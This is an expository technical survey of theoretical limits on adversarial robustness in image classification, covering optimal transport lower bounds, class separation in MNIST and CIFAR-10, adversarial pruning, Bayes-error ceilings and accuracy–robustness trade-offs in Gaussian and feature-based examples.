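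The plan also gives an attack that works against every classifier. The attacker moves 0 and 1 to 0.5, and 3 and 3.5 to 3.25. Each new input comes from one plus point and one minus point, so any label is wrong for one of the two points. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) describes how to compute such an attack by matching.

To prove that no better plan exists, we can use a second formula for the same quantity, which Pydi and Jog take from a theorem of Strassen:

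$$D_\varepsilon(p,q)=\sup_A\bigl[p(A)-q(A^{2\varepsilon})\bigr].$$

$A$ ranges over closed sets, and $A^{2\varepsilon}$ contains everything within 2ε of $A$. Let $A$ consist of the plus points at 3 and 4, which have 2/3 of the plus probability. At ε = 0.6, the only minus point within 1.2 of either is 3.5, which has 1/3 of the minus probability. Any plan must therefore pair at least 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 of the plus probability with minus points more than 1.2 away.

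When ε = 0, two inputs are within 2ε of each other only if they are identical, and the formula gives the error of the Bayes classifier. If every pair in some plan is within 2ε, no classifier can do better than random guessing.

Pydi and Jog also derive a weaker bound from the average distance between paired points. In the example, the lowest possible average is about 2.17, mostly because 4 and 9 are so far apart. At ε = 0.6 this bound is below zero, so it is useless. Even at ε = 2 it gives a minimum error of 23%, while the true minimum is still 33%. A few distant pairs can make the average large even when many pairs are close. The exact formula avoids this problem because it depends only on whether each pair is within 2ε.

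Dohmatob allows any rule for what an attacker may change, including rules that no distance can describe, such as erasing pixels. The transport formula is then a lower bound on the error, but not always exact. For attacks limited by distance, it is exact if any two points have a midpoint in the input space. The condition matters because if 0 and 1 were the only possible inputs, an attacker with a budget of ε = 0.5 couldn't move either point, even though they are only 2ε apart.

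### Bounds for image data sets

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the bound for classes 3 and 7 of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 (cats and horses in CIFAR-10's usual numbering), using 2,000 training images per class. For each dataset, they calculated the four million distances between images of different classes, then found the one-to-one pairing with the fewest pairs more than 2ε apart.

In the ℓ∞ norm, the lower bound on the error was almost always zero. The exception was at ε = 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey one, so no classifier can exceed 50% accuracy. The ℓ2 bound was more informative, although the perturbation needed to reduce the best classifier to guessing was much larger for CIFAR-10 than for the other two data sets.

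For comparison, they adversarially trained a small three-layer network on each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and a larger network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. On clean images, the small networks reached 99.9% accuracy and ResNet-18 reached 97%. Under a PGD attack, their errors were above the theoretical minimum, and the gap grew with the budget, especially on CIFAR-10. Training did not converge above ℓ2 budgets of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10.

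The true gap may be larger, because PGD can miss successful attacks. Difficulty with unfamiliar images can't explain the gap, because the comparison uses the same data for the bound and the networks.

Pydi and Jog studied classes 3 and 5, which are cats and dogs in CIFAR-10. For MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, a set of house numbers from street photographs, they sampled 5,000 images per class. For CIFAR-10, the bound on the error was zero up to an ℓ∞ budget of 40/255, five times the usual 8/255. It was also zero at an ℓ2 budget of 3, twice the budget of 1.5 at which Bhagoji and colleagues' training on CIFAR-10 stopped converging. The two papers use different pairs of classes, but both report similar results for other pairs. Conflicts between training images therefore do not explain why training failed at 1.5, and the network or the training method is a more likely cause.

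### From a sample to the distribution

A bound of zero shows that the sampled images do not conflict with each other, but not that a classifier can be robust on new images. Suppose that inputs are spread evenly through a space of 3,072 dimensions and that a coin toss decides each label. No classifier can be right more than half the time on new inputs. But a sample of a few thousand points will almost certainly contain no close pairs, so at a small ε the bound for the sample will be zero, which a classifier can reach by memorizing the sample.

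A bound above zero is stronger evidence because it is a proven limit for the sampled points and, on average, does not exceed the lowest possible error for the distribution. The average cannot be higher because the best classifier for the distribution has the same error on average over random samples as it has on the distribution, and the best classifier for each sample does at least as well on that sample. A single small sample can still contain an unusual number of conflicts by chance.

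Pydi and Jog also doubt that a perfectly robust classifier exists for real images at large budgets. To get a more informative bound, they replaced each image with a cloud of Gaussian noise, like the noise that some training methods add to images. They used the matching between the original images to pair the clouds, then applied an exact transport formula for Gaussians within each pair. Any valid transport plan gives a lower bound on the error, even if a better plan exists.

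For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 3, this raised the bound from 0 to 25% when the noise had a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes. Two clouds of noise whose centres are that distance apart overlap so much that the best classifier gets 16% of inputs wrong even without an attacker. The typical length of the noise across all 3,072 pixel values is about 28 times the average distance between images. The 25% bound therefore applies to heavily noised images, and a classifier trained on them could have a lower error on the original photographs.

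### Removing conflicting points before training

Yang, Rashtchian, Wang and Chaudhuri (2020) use the same idea as a defence in *Robustness for Non-parametric Classification*. Their method, adversarial pruning, removes as few training points as possible so that the remaining points of different classes are far enough apart, then trains an ordinary classifier on the rest. If every remaining pair of points from different classes is more than 2ε apart, the nearest-neighbour rule has a radius above ε at every remaining point, by the half-distance guarantee. With two classes, this gives the highest possible robust accuracy on the training set. Pydi and Jog cite the paper among results showing that such methods can find the most robust classifier if the data is well separated.

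However, pruning can reduce clean accuracy more than necessary. At ε = 0.3 in the six-point example, it removes the point at 3.5. The nearest remaining points are at 3 and 4, so the nearest-neighbour rule labels 3.5 as plus. Robust accuracy is 5/6, the best possible, but clean accuracy is also 5/6, when another classifier could have labelled all six points correctly. At ε = 0.6, pruning removes the points at 0 and 3.5, which produces two wrong labels when only one is necessary. Pruning discards the removed points' labels, so the rule cannot use them to keep a smaller radius around those points where one is possible.

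One remedy is to give each ball around a kept point the class of its centre, and to apply the nearest-neighbour rule with all the original points everywhere else. In the example, this restores the label of 3.5 at ε = 0.3 and the label of 0 at ε = 0.6, without reducing robust accuracy at either budget.

### Three or more classes and randomized answers

König's theorem no longer applies with three classes. Suppose three points of different classes form a triangle with sides of length 1, and ε is 0.55. Every pair conflicts, so a classifier must give up robustness at two of the three points. But the largest matching contains only one edge, because any two edges of a triangle share a node. In general, the number of points to give up is at least the size of the largest matching and at most twice that size, since removing both ends of every edge in the matching removes all conflicts. Finding the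 exact number can be computationally hard.

A randomized classifier, which gives each input a probability for every class, can raise expected robust accuracy here from 33% to 50%, assuming the attacker knows the probabilities but not the random draw. The three balls of radius 0.55 overlap in pairs, but no input lies in all three, because the centre of the triangle is 0.577 from each corner. Wherever two balls overlap, the classifier can therefore give each of the two classes a probability of 1/2, so each point gets its correct label at least half the time under any attack. At ε = 0.6, all three balls contain the centre, where the three probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so randomizing no longer helps.

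With two classes, randomization does not reduce the number of points that must be given up. The guaranteed probabilities of the correct labels for two conflicting points add up to at most 1, so a randomized classifier still gives up at least one point on average for each edge in a matching.

A graph of pairs can't distinguish ε = 0.55 from ε = 0.6 in the triangle. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker*, use a conflict hypergraph instead, in which one edge can join more than two points. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, work with the same kind of group constraint. For a finite sample of $N$ points, let $g_i$ be the probability of the correct label that the classifier guarantees throughout the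 ball around point $i$. The best expected robust accuracy is

$$\max_{g\ge0}\ \frac1N\sum_i g_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad\sum_{i\in A}g_i\le1$$

for every group $A$ of points from different classes whose balls all share an input. A single point counts as a group, so no probability exceeds 1.

The number of groups grows quickly with the number of classes, but a program can ignore the larger groups. Dropping constraints can only raise the calculated accuracy, so the lower bound on the error remains valid. In the triangle at ε = 0.6, considering only pairs gives a lower bound of 50%, while the true minimum error is 67%.

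García Trillos and García Trillos tested this on 50 MNIST images of each of the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9, with ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. Groups of up to three points gave tighter bounds than pairs alone, but only slightly tighter at small budgets. In ℓ∞ the bound rose in steps, because the distances between images tend to cluster around certain values.

Their main contribution is to extend such bounds to other losses, including cross-entropy, the loss most commonly used to train classifiers. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability. It is never smaller than the error probability, so a lower bound on the error is also a lower bound on cross-entropy, though often a loose one. For example, if three equally likely classes are impossible to tell apart, the lowest error is 0.67 and the lowest cross-entropy is about 1.10.

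The choice of loss also changes how much each point is given up. With cross-entropy, the constraints stay the same, but the program maximizes the sum of the logarithms of $g_i$. A probability of zero would make the loss infinite, so no point can be given up completely.

In the six-point example at ε = 0.3, maximizing expected robust accuracy gives the points at 3 and 4 a guaranteed probability of 1 and the point at 3.5 a probability of 0. Minimizing cross-entropy instead gives the points at 3 and 4 a probability of 2/3 and the point at 3.5 a probability of 1/3. If the classifier draws its answers at random with these probabilities, expected robust accuracy falls from 83% to 78%. If it always picks the more probable label, it is still robust at 3 and 4, and robust accuracy is 83% again.

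## How far apart the classes lie in image data sets

Being robust at one image can conflict with being robust at another only if the two belong to different classes and lie within twice the perturbation budget of each other. At the usual budgets, images of different classes in CIFAR-10 and several similar data sets are farther apart than that. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured these distances in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* and concluded that these data sets do not force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. This is right for the collected images, but it is less clear for new photographs and for inputs that lie between photographs.

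### Distances between images

Yang and colleagues measured the distance between images in the ℓ∞ norm. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image of another class. One of their four data sets, Restricted ImageNet, contains photographs from a subset of ImageNet's classes.

| Data set | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Half the training separation |
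|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.11 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.09 |

For CIFAR-10, the separation of 0.212 is 54 pixel steps, so any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54 steps in at least one value. The first conflict appears at a budget of 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. SVHN's closest pair conflicts at 12/255, the lowest budget among these data sets. Restricted ImageNet has a very small budget, but its separation of 46 steps would also be enough for RobustBench's ImageNet budget of 4/255.

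Yang and colleagues excluded three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN: two copies of one image, labelled once as a 1 and once as a 5, and one very noisy image. They also excluded eight images from Restricted ImageNet: two noisy images and three pairs of identical images, each pair labelled once as a cat and once as a dog. With the duplicates included, both data sets would have a separation of zero, and no classifier could get every label right even without an attacker. But a classifier has to misclassify only one image in each identical pair, so the duplicates lower the best possible accuracy by less than 0.01%.

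Classes can be well separated even when their labels mean nothing, because in ℓ∞ a large difference in one pixel value is enough to keep two images apart. When Yang and colleagues gave every image a random label, the separation of CIFAR-10's training set fell from 0.212 to 0.125, and that of MNIST from 0.737 to 0.231. They took this as evidence that real classes lie further apart than arbitrary groups of images. But the separations with random labels are still more than twice the budget, so these images do not conflict either, as with the labels decided by a coin toss.

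### A smooth classifier for separated classes

Yang and colleagues prove that separated classes always allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Suppose that any two inputs of different classes are at least $2r$ apart, and let $X_i$ be the set of all inputs of class $i$ that can occur. The classifier gives each class the score

$$f_i(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X_i)}{r}$$

and answers with the class that has the lowest score. An image of class $y$ has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. By the triangle inequality, moving the image by a distance δ changes each score by at most δ/$r$. After any move shorter than $r$, the correct class's score is still below 1 and the other scores are still above 1, so the answer stays the same.

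With $r=0.106$, half of CIFAR-10's training separation, a change of 8/255 raises the correct class's score to at most 0.30, and the other classes' scores remain at 1.70 or more.

A function is locally Lipschitz with constant $L$ if, near a given point, its output changes by at most $L$ times the distance moved. Here the constant is $1/r$. For two classes, a single score is enough:

$$f(x)=\frac{\mathrm{dist}(x,X_-)-\mathrm{dist}(x,X_+)}{2r}.$$

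The classifier outputs "plus" where the score is positive and "minus" where it is negative. With the plus point at 0 and the minus point at 1, $r$ is 0.5. The score is 1 at the plus point, 0.2 at position 0.4, 0 at the boundary and −1 at the minus point. A network whose score had such a gentle slope would be robust, so Yang and colleagues measured the slope in trained networks.

The proof requires $X_i$ to contain every image of the class that can occur, including those nobody has taken, which is impossible for photographs. If $X_i$ contains only the training images, the classifier becomes the nearest-neighbour rule, whose guarantee for new images is weak.

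Yang and colleagues also tested whether ordinary networks are large enough to be robust at all of these images. They trained networks with access to the test set, which is not allowed in a normal evaluation. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 100.00% clean accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack at a budget of 0.031. On SVHN, the figures were 100.00% and 99.90%, and on MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, they were 99.99% and 99.98%. Attacks can overestimate robust accuracy, but these results make it unlikely that conflicts or a lack of capacity explain the much lower scores of networks trained normally.

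### Why trained networks still fall short

The table below gives results for CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031, using PGD with ten steps. Robust accuracy on the training images is the published test figure plus the published gap between training and test. Yang and colleagues estimated the Lipschitz constant by searching the ball around each test image for the input where the network's scores changed most relative to the distance moved, then averaging these ratios across images. Gradient regularization penalizes steep changes in the loss during training. In TRADES, β is the weight of the penalty for changing the answer near a training image.

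| Training method | Clean accuracy, training | Clean accuracy, test | Robust accuracy, training | Robust accuracy, test | Estimated Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100.0% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 426 |
| Gradient regularization | 94.9% | 80.7% | 25.3% | 21.3% | 29 |
| Adversarial training | 99.8% | 83.5% | 93.5% | 43.5% | 26 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 99.8% | 85.6% | 94.3% | 46.6% | 22 |
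| TRADES, β = 6 | 98.9% | 84.5% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 13 |

Adversarial training reached 93.5% robust accuracy on its training images, close to the theoretical optimum, but only 43.5% on the test images. Yang and colleagues therefore blame current methods, because some do not make the network smooth enough and the others make it smooth enough but generalize poorly.

The evidence for poor generalization is stronger. Smoothness and robust accuracy tend to rise together, but a network trained with gradient regularization was almost as smooth as an adversarially trained one and had only half its robust accuracy. Extra smoothness can also lower a small network's accuracy. On MNIST, raising β from 1 to 6 reduced a small network's clean accuracy from 99.3% to 97.5% and its robust accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. A larger network kept its clean accuracy of 99.6%, and its robust accuracy rose from 98.1%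 to 98.7%.

Yang and colleagues then added dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting. With TRADES at β = 6, robust accuracy on SVHN rose from 58.1% to 63.2% and clean accuracy from 91.8% to 93.5%. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, while clean accuracy barely changed. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images shrank from 42.7 to 26.5 percentage points, mostly because robust accuracy on the training images fell from 91.2% to 78.8%. With standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10, dropout raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points but did not improve robust accuracy.

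Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be due to chance. A stronger attack usually lowered robust accuracy by another one to five points but did not change the overall pattern.

### Nearest neighbours in pixel space

Even when classes are separated, a new image may not lie near other images of its own class. In *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) tested the nearest-neighbour rule on raw pixels to see how much this matters.

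| Data set | Nearest-neighbour accuracy in ℓ∞ | Nearest-neighbour accuracy in ℓ2 |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78.9% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.2% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.5% | 17.6% |
| STL-10 | 11.3% | 28.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ rule has a radius of at least 27/255 at every training image, yet it labels fewer than one in five test images correctly, compared with one in ten for random guessing. One of the paper's other tables lists the ℓ∞ error rates under the heading "accuracy".

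Yang and colleagues' use of random labels helps to explain this. The average CIFAR-10 test image is 0.479 from the nearest training image of another class. With random labels, the average distance to the nearest image with a different label is 0.475. Nine in ten images then have a different label, so this is close to the distance to the nearest image of any class. The nearest image of another class is therefore hardly further away than the nearest image of any class. On MNIST the difference is larger, 0.990 with the true labels against 0.904 with random ones, and the rule is much more accurate.

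Park and colleagues propose a stricter condition than separation. They call a data set aligned if any two images of the same class are closer together than any two images of different classes. The nearest-neighbour rule is always right on such data. None of their data sets is aligned in ℓ∞, because each class contains two images that differ by the full range from 0 to 1 in some pixel value. The rule can still work well on data that isn't aligned. In ℓ2, MNIST isn't aligned either, but the rule is right 96.9% of the time.

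The failure of one simple rule doesn't show that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent in the pixels, as Park and colleagues conclude. Their ordinary network classified 92.9% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly from the same pixels, though the PGD attack reduced this to zero. With standard adversarial training, the network reached 83.8% on clean images and 49.2% under attack. With their own method, which trains the network to place images of the same class close together in its internal features, it reached 91.0% and 57.8%. If a different training method can raise both accuracies, the pixels did not make the lower ones unavoidable.

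### A ceiling from estimated overlap

Classes can overlap even if no two collected images are close, as the random labels show. Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, tried to estimate this overlap and calculate how far it limits every classifier. Their method has four steps:

1. Estimate how probable each input is under each class. For photographs, Zhang and Sun used kernel density estimation, which places a small bump of probability on every known image of the class and adds the bumps together.
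2. Blur each estimate by averaging it over the ball of radius ε. They prove that this cannot reduce the Bayes classifier's error.
3. Give each input its most probable class after blurring, and mark the strip of inputs that have more than one of these classes within ε.
4. Count all the probability in the strip as error. Elsewhere, count only the probability of the less likely classes.

If $q$ is the blurred distribution and $K$ the strip, the estimated minimum error is

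$$\zeta=\int_K q(x)\,dx+\int_{\text{outside }K}\Bigl(1-\max_k q(k\mid x)\Bigr)q(x)\,dx.$$

For CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255, this gives a ceiling of 67.49% on certified accuracy. Zhang and Sun compare it with published results, which rose from 53.89% in 2017 to 62.84% in 2023. They also tested Moons, a two-dimensional synthetic data set whose distribution they knew exactly. The Bayes classifier's error there is 8.54%, and the ceiling at ε = 0.15 is 85.72%. A network trained for certification reached 84.24%.

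The CIFAR-10 ceiling depends entirely on the density estimate. If the estimate's bumps were so narrow that all the probability lay on the training images, the formula would count an error only where two images of different classes were within 3ε = 6/255 of each other. The closest pair is 54/255 apart, so the ceiling would be 100%. The missing 32.5 percentage points must therefore come from probability that the estimate places away from the training images. Some probability belongs there, because new photographs will differ from the training images, but the amount depends on the width of the bumps. The paper's main text does not state this width or test how the ceiling changes with it. Pydi and Jog's bound for noisy images has a similar weakness.

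The formula can also give a ceiling that is too low when the distribution is known. For example, if the plus point is at 0, the minus point is at 1 and ε = 0.4, blurring spreads the plus point evenly from −0.4 to 0.4 and the minus point from 0.6 to 1.4. Every input between 0.2 and 0.8 is within 0.4 of both intervals, and a quarter of the blurred probability lies there, so the ceiling is 75%. But a boundary at 0.5 gives both points a radius of 0.5, so robust accuracy is 100%. The ceiling is too low because the formula requires robustness around inputs that the blurring has already moved by up to ε. For photographs, 67.49% is best read as a rough estimate rather than a proven limit.

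Zhang and Sun answer the argument from separation by pointing out that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, so an image that looks like a cat may really show the back of a dog. They cite CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for CIFAR-10 images, in which more than a third of the images have no single agreed label. This is good evidence that the classes overlap, though the overlap may be mild, since they estimate the Bayes classifier's error on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 at only 3.1% to 5.2%.

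The ceiling also depends on how strictly we define robustness. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) shows that the ceiling is higher if the definition allows a small share of the inputs in each ball to get a different answer.

### Mixtures of images

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones raise a different objection, about the shape of the boundary, in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*. They argue that half the separation overstates the robust radius that training can usefully aim for. For each image, they took as many nearest neighbours from another class as the image has dimensions, then found the weighted average of these neighbours that lies closest to the image. This average matters because a flat boundary with all the neighbours on one side also has every weighted average of them on that side.

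In the three-point example, the tent gave every point a radius of 0.54. No straight line could do this, because the midpoint of the two plus points is only 0.4 from the minus point. For four image data sets, the table compares half the separation with the distance to the closest mixture, both in ℓ2.

| Data set | Half the separation | Smallest distance from an image to a mixture of another class |
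|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

The mixture is closer than half the separation for SVHN and CIFAR-10, but not for the two simpler data sets. (Another table in the paper gives 1.003 and 0.525 for SVHN, with the same conclusion.) Of the 450,000 combinations of an image and another class in CIFAR-10, 132 have a mixture closer to the image than half the separation.

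Kienitz and colleagues treat the smaller distance as the largest usable budget. They argue that with a larger budget, robust training has to keep an image's label on a mixture for which that label may be wrong. Most of the 132 CIFAR-10 mixtures looked like heavily blurred versions of the original image, with no recognizable object. Training on them as if they were clear examples of the original class amounts to adding label noise.

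This does not reduce the radius that a classifier can achieve at the images, because a bent boundary can still give every image a radius of half the separation. An unrecognizable blur also has no true label, so the classifier cannot get it wrong. But the mixtures do suggest that robust networks need more complicated boundaries. Kienitz and colleagues tested thirteen robust models from RobustBench on the 132 mixtures, along with versions of the same networks that they had retrained in the ordinary way. In the four pairs reported in the main text, the robust models assigned the original image's label to between 79% and 94% of the mixtures, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary versions.

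The evidence that mixtures harm training is inconsistent. Adding the 132 closest mixtures to the training set had no measurable effect on accuracy. Kienitz and colleagues then added 26,608 mixtures, each less than half as far from its original image as that image's nearest neighbour in the other class. When given the original images' labels, these mixtures lowered clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10. They raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 52.1% to 60.0%, but lowered it under defocus blur from 69.1% to 64.7%. When given the other class's label, the same mixtures raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, mixtures with either label lowered clean accuracy.

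It is also hard to apply the ℓ2 limit to the usual ℓ∞ budgets. Changing 340 pixel values by 8/255 each gives an ℓ2 length of 0.578. At 4/255, reaching that length takes 1,360 changes, which is possible because a CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values in total. Kienitz and colleagues consider it impossible because they count only the pixels. A change of that length may still not reach the mixture, because some values may have to change by more than the budget allows.

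### Changes that alter the true class

A blurred mixture has no clear label, but other small changes can produce a recognizable image of another class. Tramèr and colleagues (2020) and Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) deliberately made small changes that altered what people see in an image. A model that keeps its original answer after such a change is over-robust, because it counts as robust under the usual definition but gives the wrong label.

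A change smaller than half the separation could still alter the digit people see. In a hypothetical example, a grey stroke five pixels long closes the open top of a handwritten 4. If the stroke changes each pixel by half the full range, its ℓ2 length is √5 × 0.5, or about 1.12, which is less than 1.199, half of MNIST's ℓ2 separation. A classifier that is robust within a radius of 1.199 around the original image must still answer "4" for the changed image, even if most people now see a 9.

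Distances between collected images cannot show whether an actual budget permits such changes, because that depends on what people see. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that some dogs may look like cats, but note that such pictures are mostly absent from the standard data sets. Adding images can never increase the separation, and a single one can reduce it sharply. If someone added the altered digit to MNIST as a 9, the ℓ2 separation would fall from 2.398 to at most 1.12, and the first conflict would appear at a budget of 0.56 or less instead of 1.20.

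At 8/255, the measured distances rule out conflicts with the training images as the reason adversarially trained networks misclassify so many of CIFAR-10's test images. They do not show whether a network can learn to be equally robust on images it has never seen, or whether the original label is still correct for every perturbation within the budget.

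## Overlapping classes: distributions whose most robust classifier is not the most accurate

The classes in CIFAR-10 may overlap even though the collected images do not conflict at the usual perturbation sizes. If they do, the classifier that makes the fewest errors on clean inputs may not be the one that makes the fewest under attack. For simple distributions, we can calculate the difference exactly.

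### A common class and a rare one

Suppose each input is a single number. Plus inputs make up 90% of the data and follow N(+1, 1), a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Minus inputs make up the other 10% and follow N(−1, 1). The classifier labels inputs above a threshold $c$ "plus" and inputs below it "minus".

Without an attacker, the best threshold is the input at which both classes are equally likely. The odds of plus against minus at $x$ are $9e^{2x}$, which equal 1 at $c=-\tfrac12\ln 9\approx-1.10$. This is the Bayes classifier's boundary, and it lies slightly beyond the mean of the minus class because minus inputs are rare.

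An attacker with budget ε can push a plus input below the threshold if it starts below $c+\varepsilon$, and a minus input above it if it starts above $c-\varepsilon$. The error under attack is therefore

$$0.9\Pr[N(1,1)\le c+\varepsilon]+0.1\Pr[N(-1,1)\ge c-\varepsilon]$$
$$=0.9\Pr[N(1-\varepsilon,1)\le c]+0.1\Pr[N(-1+\varepsilon,1)\ge c].$$

The second line is the clean error for two classes whose means have each moved towards the other by ε. At ε = 0.5 the means are 0.5 and −0.5, the odds become $9e^{x}$, and the best threshold is $-\ln 9\approx-2.20$. For any ε below 1, it is

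$$c_\varepsilon=-\frac{\ln 9}{2(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Threshold | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Clean accuracy, common class | Clean accuracy, rare class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1.10 (best without an attacker) | 93.0% | 87.8% | 98.2% | 46.1% |
| −1.50 | 92.5% | 89.5% | 99.4% | 30.9% |
| −2.20 (best under attack) | 91.1% | 90.1% | 99.9% | 11.6% |
| None (always "plus") | 90.0% | 90.0% | 100% | 0% |

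The rare class bears almost all of the accuracy loss that comes with the added robustness. About a third of its points lie between −2.20 and −1.10, where the most robust classifier mislabels them. At −1.5, for example, it predicts plus even though 69% of inputs there are minus. Moving the threshold from −1.10 to −1.50 raises robust accuracy by 1.7 points and lowers clean accuracy by 0.5. Moving it the rest of the way to −2.20 raises robust accuracy by only 0.6 points and lowers clean accuracy by 1.4.

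The threshold moves because plus inputs become more common to its right. When it is at −1.10, the attacker can barely push plus inputs at −0.60 and minus inputs at −1.60 across it. The plus inputs at −0.60 are three times as dense as the minus inputs at −1.60, so a small shift to the left protects three plus inputs for every minus input that it exposes.

Robust accuracy is a poor measure of a classifier in this example. The Bayes classifier has lower robust accuracy than a classifier that ignores its input and always answers "plus", and the most robust classifier beats that constant classifier by only 0.1 points. The shifted means meet at ε = 1, and for ε ≥ 1 no classifier has higher robust accuracy than the constant one.

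When the classes have equal shares, the logarithm in the formula is zero, so the best threshold is 0 for every ε below 1. This threshold gives a clean accuracy of 84.1% and a robust accuracy of 69.1% at ε = 0.5. No other classifier can improve on either figure, so there is no trade-off, even though the attack lowers accuracy by 15 points.

In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2022), Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues prove the general result for ℓ2 attacks in any number of dimensions. They also prove that a more complicated classifier would not help, so a larger network or more data cannot remove the trade-off. Of all regions with a given probability under a normal distribution, a half-line gains the least probability when expanded to include every point within ε. We can therefore replace the region where plus inputs are misclassified with a half-line of the same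 probability, without raising the error under attack, and do the same for minus inputs. The two half-lines together cover the whole line, so a single threshold is at least as accurate as the original classifier, with or without an attack.

### Dropping the middle class

With three classes, a trade-off can appear even when the classes have equal shares of the data. Dobriban and colleagues place a middle class, with a 30% share, between two outer classes with 35% each. If the means are −2, 0 and 2 and each class has standard deviation 1, the Bayes classifier gives the middle class the interval from −0.92 to 0.92. Its clean accuracy is 79.5%, and its robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 60.1%.

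Among classifiers that assign the middle class at most one interval, the most robust never predicts that class. It predicts one outer class below 0 and the other above 0. Robust accuracy rises to 65.3%, but clean accuracy falls to 68.4% and accuracy on the middle class falls from 64% to zero.

The middle class has a neighbour on each side, so an attacker can push its points out in either direction. If its interval is no wider than 2ε, the attacker can push out every point, and the interval still leaves less space for the outer classes. The best interval is therefore either empty or wider than 2ε, and it can appear suddenly as the middle class's share grows. With these means and this ε, the interval is empty until that share reaches about 38%, when the middle class is already the largest, and then runs from −1.20 to 1.20. Without an attacker, the middle class gets an interval at a share of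 just over 6%.

CIFAR-10 has the same number of images in each class, so rarity cannot explain the gaps between classes in networks trained on it. The three-class example shows that a class's position among the others can have an effect similar to rarity.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In the Gaussian examples, the most robust classifier loses a few percentage points of clean accuracy, or about eleven with three classes. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a distribution on which any classifier with nearly perfect clean accuracy has almost no robustness. The two classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, are equally common. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of $d$ further features follows $N(\eta y, 1)$, where $\eta$ is small.

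For example, let $p=0.95$, $d=10{,}000$ and $\eta=0.03$. The sign of one weak feature matches the label 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time.

An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06$y$ from every weak feature. This moves each feature's mean from 0.03$y$ to −0.03$y$, the other class's mean, so a classifier that averages the weak features is right only 0.1% of the time. The reliable feature is always +1 or −1, so the same budget cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

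No classifier can combine the accuracy of the weak features with the robustness of the reliable one. To see why, let $u$ be the classifier's clean error rate on examples whose reliable feature is right, and $v$ its clean error rate on examples whose reliable feature is wrong. Its clean error is

$$pu+(1-p)v.$$

After the attack, an example with a right reliable feature looks like a clean example of the other class with a wrong one. The classifier gives the correct answer only where it would misclassify that clean example, which happens at rate $v$. In the same way, it is correct at rate $u$ on attacked examples with a wrong reliable feature. Its accuracy under this attack is therefore

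$$pv+(1-p)u\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\bigl(pu+(1-p)v\bigr).$$

The inequality holds because $p$ is at least 1/2. Therefore, if clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, robust accuracy is at most $p\delta/(1-p)$, which is $19\delta$ for $p=0.95$. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% clean accuracy, the bound is 95%, which a classifier using only the reliable feature reaches.

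The result requires a budget ε large enough to make the weak features of one class look like those of the other. If ε is less than η, the weak features still point to the correct class after the attack, and the average of enough of them is almost always right. The reliable feature must also be imperfect, because with $p=1$ it would give 100% clean and robust accuracy by itself.

The choice of norm matters just as much. Shifting all 10,000 weak features by 0.06 has an ℓ2 length of 6, whereas flipping the reliable feature takes a change of little more than 1. With an ℓ2 budget of 1.5, an attacker can always defeat the rule that uses only the reliable feature, while the average of the weak features is still right 93% of the time.

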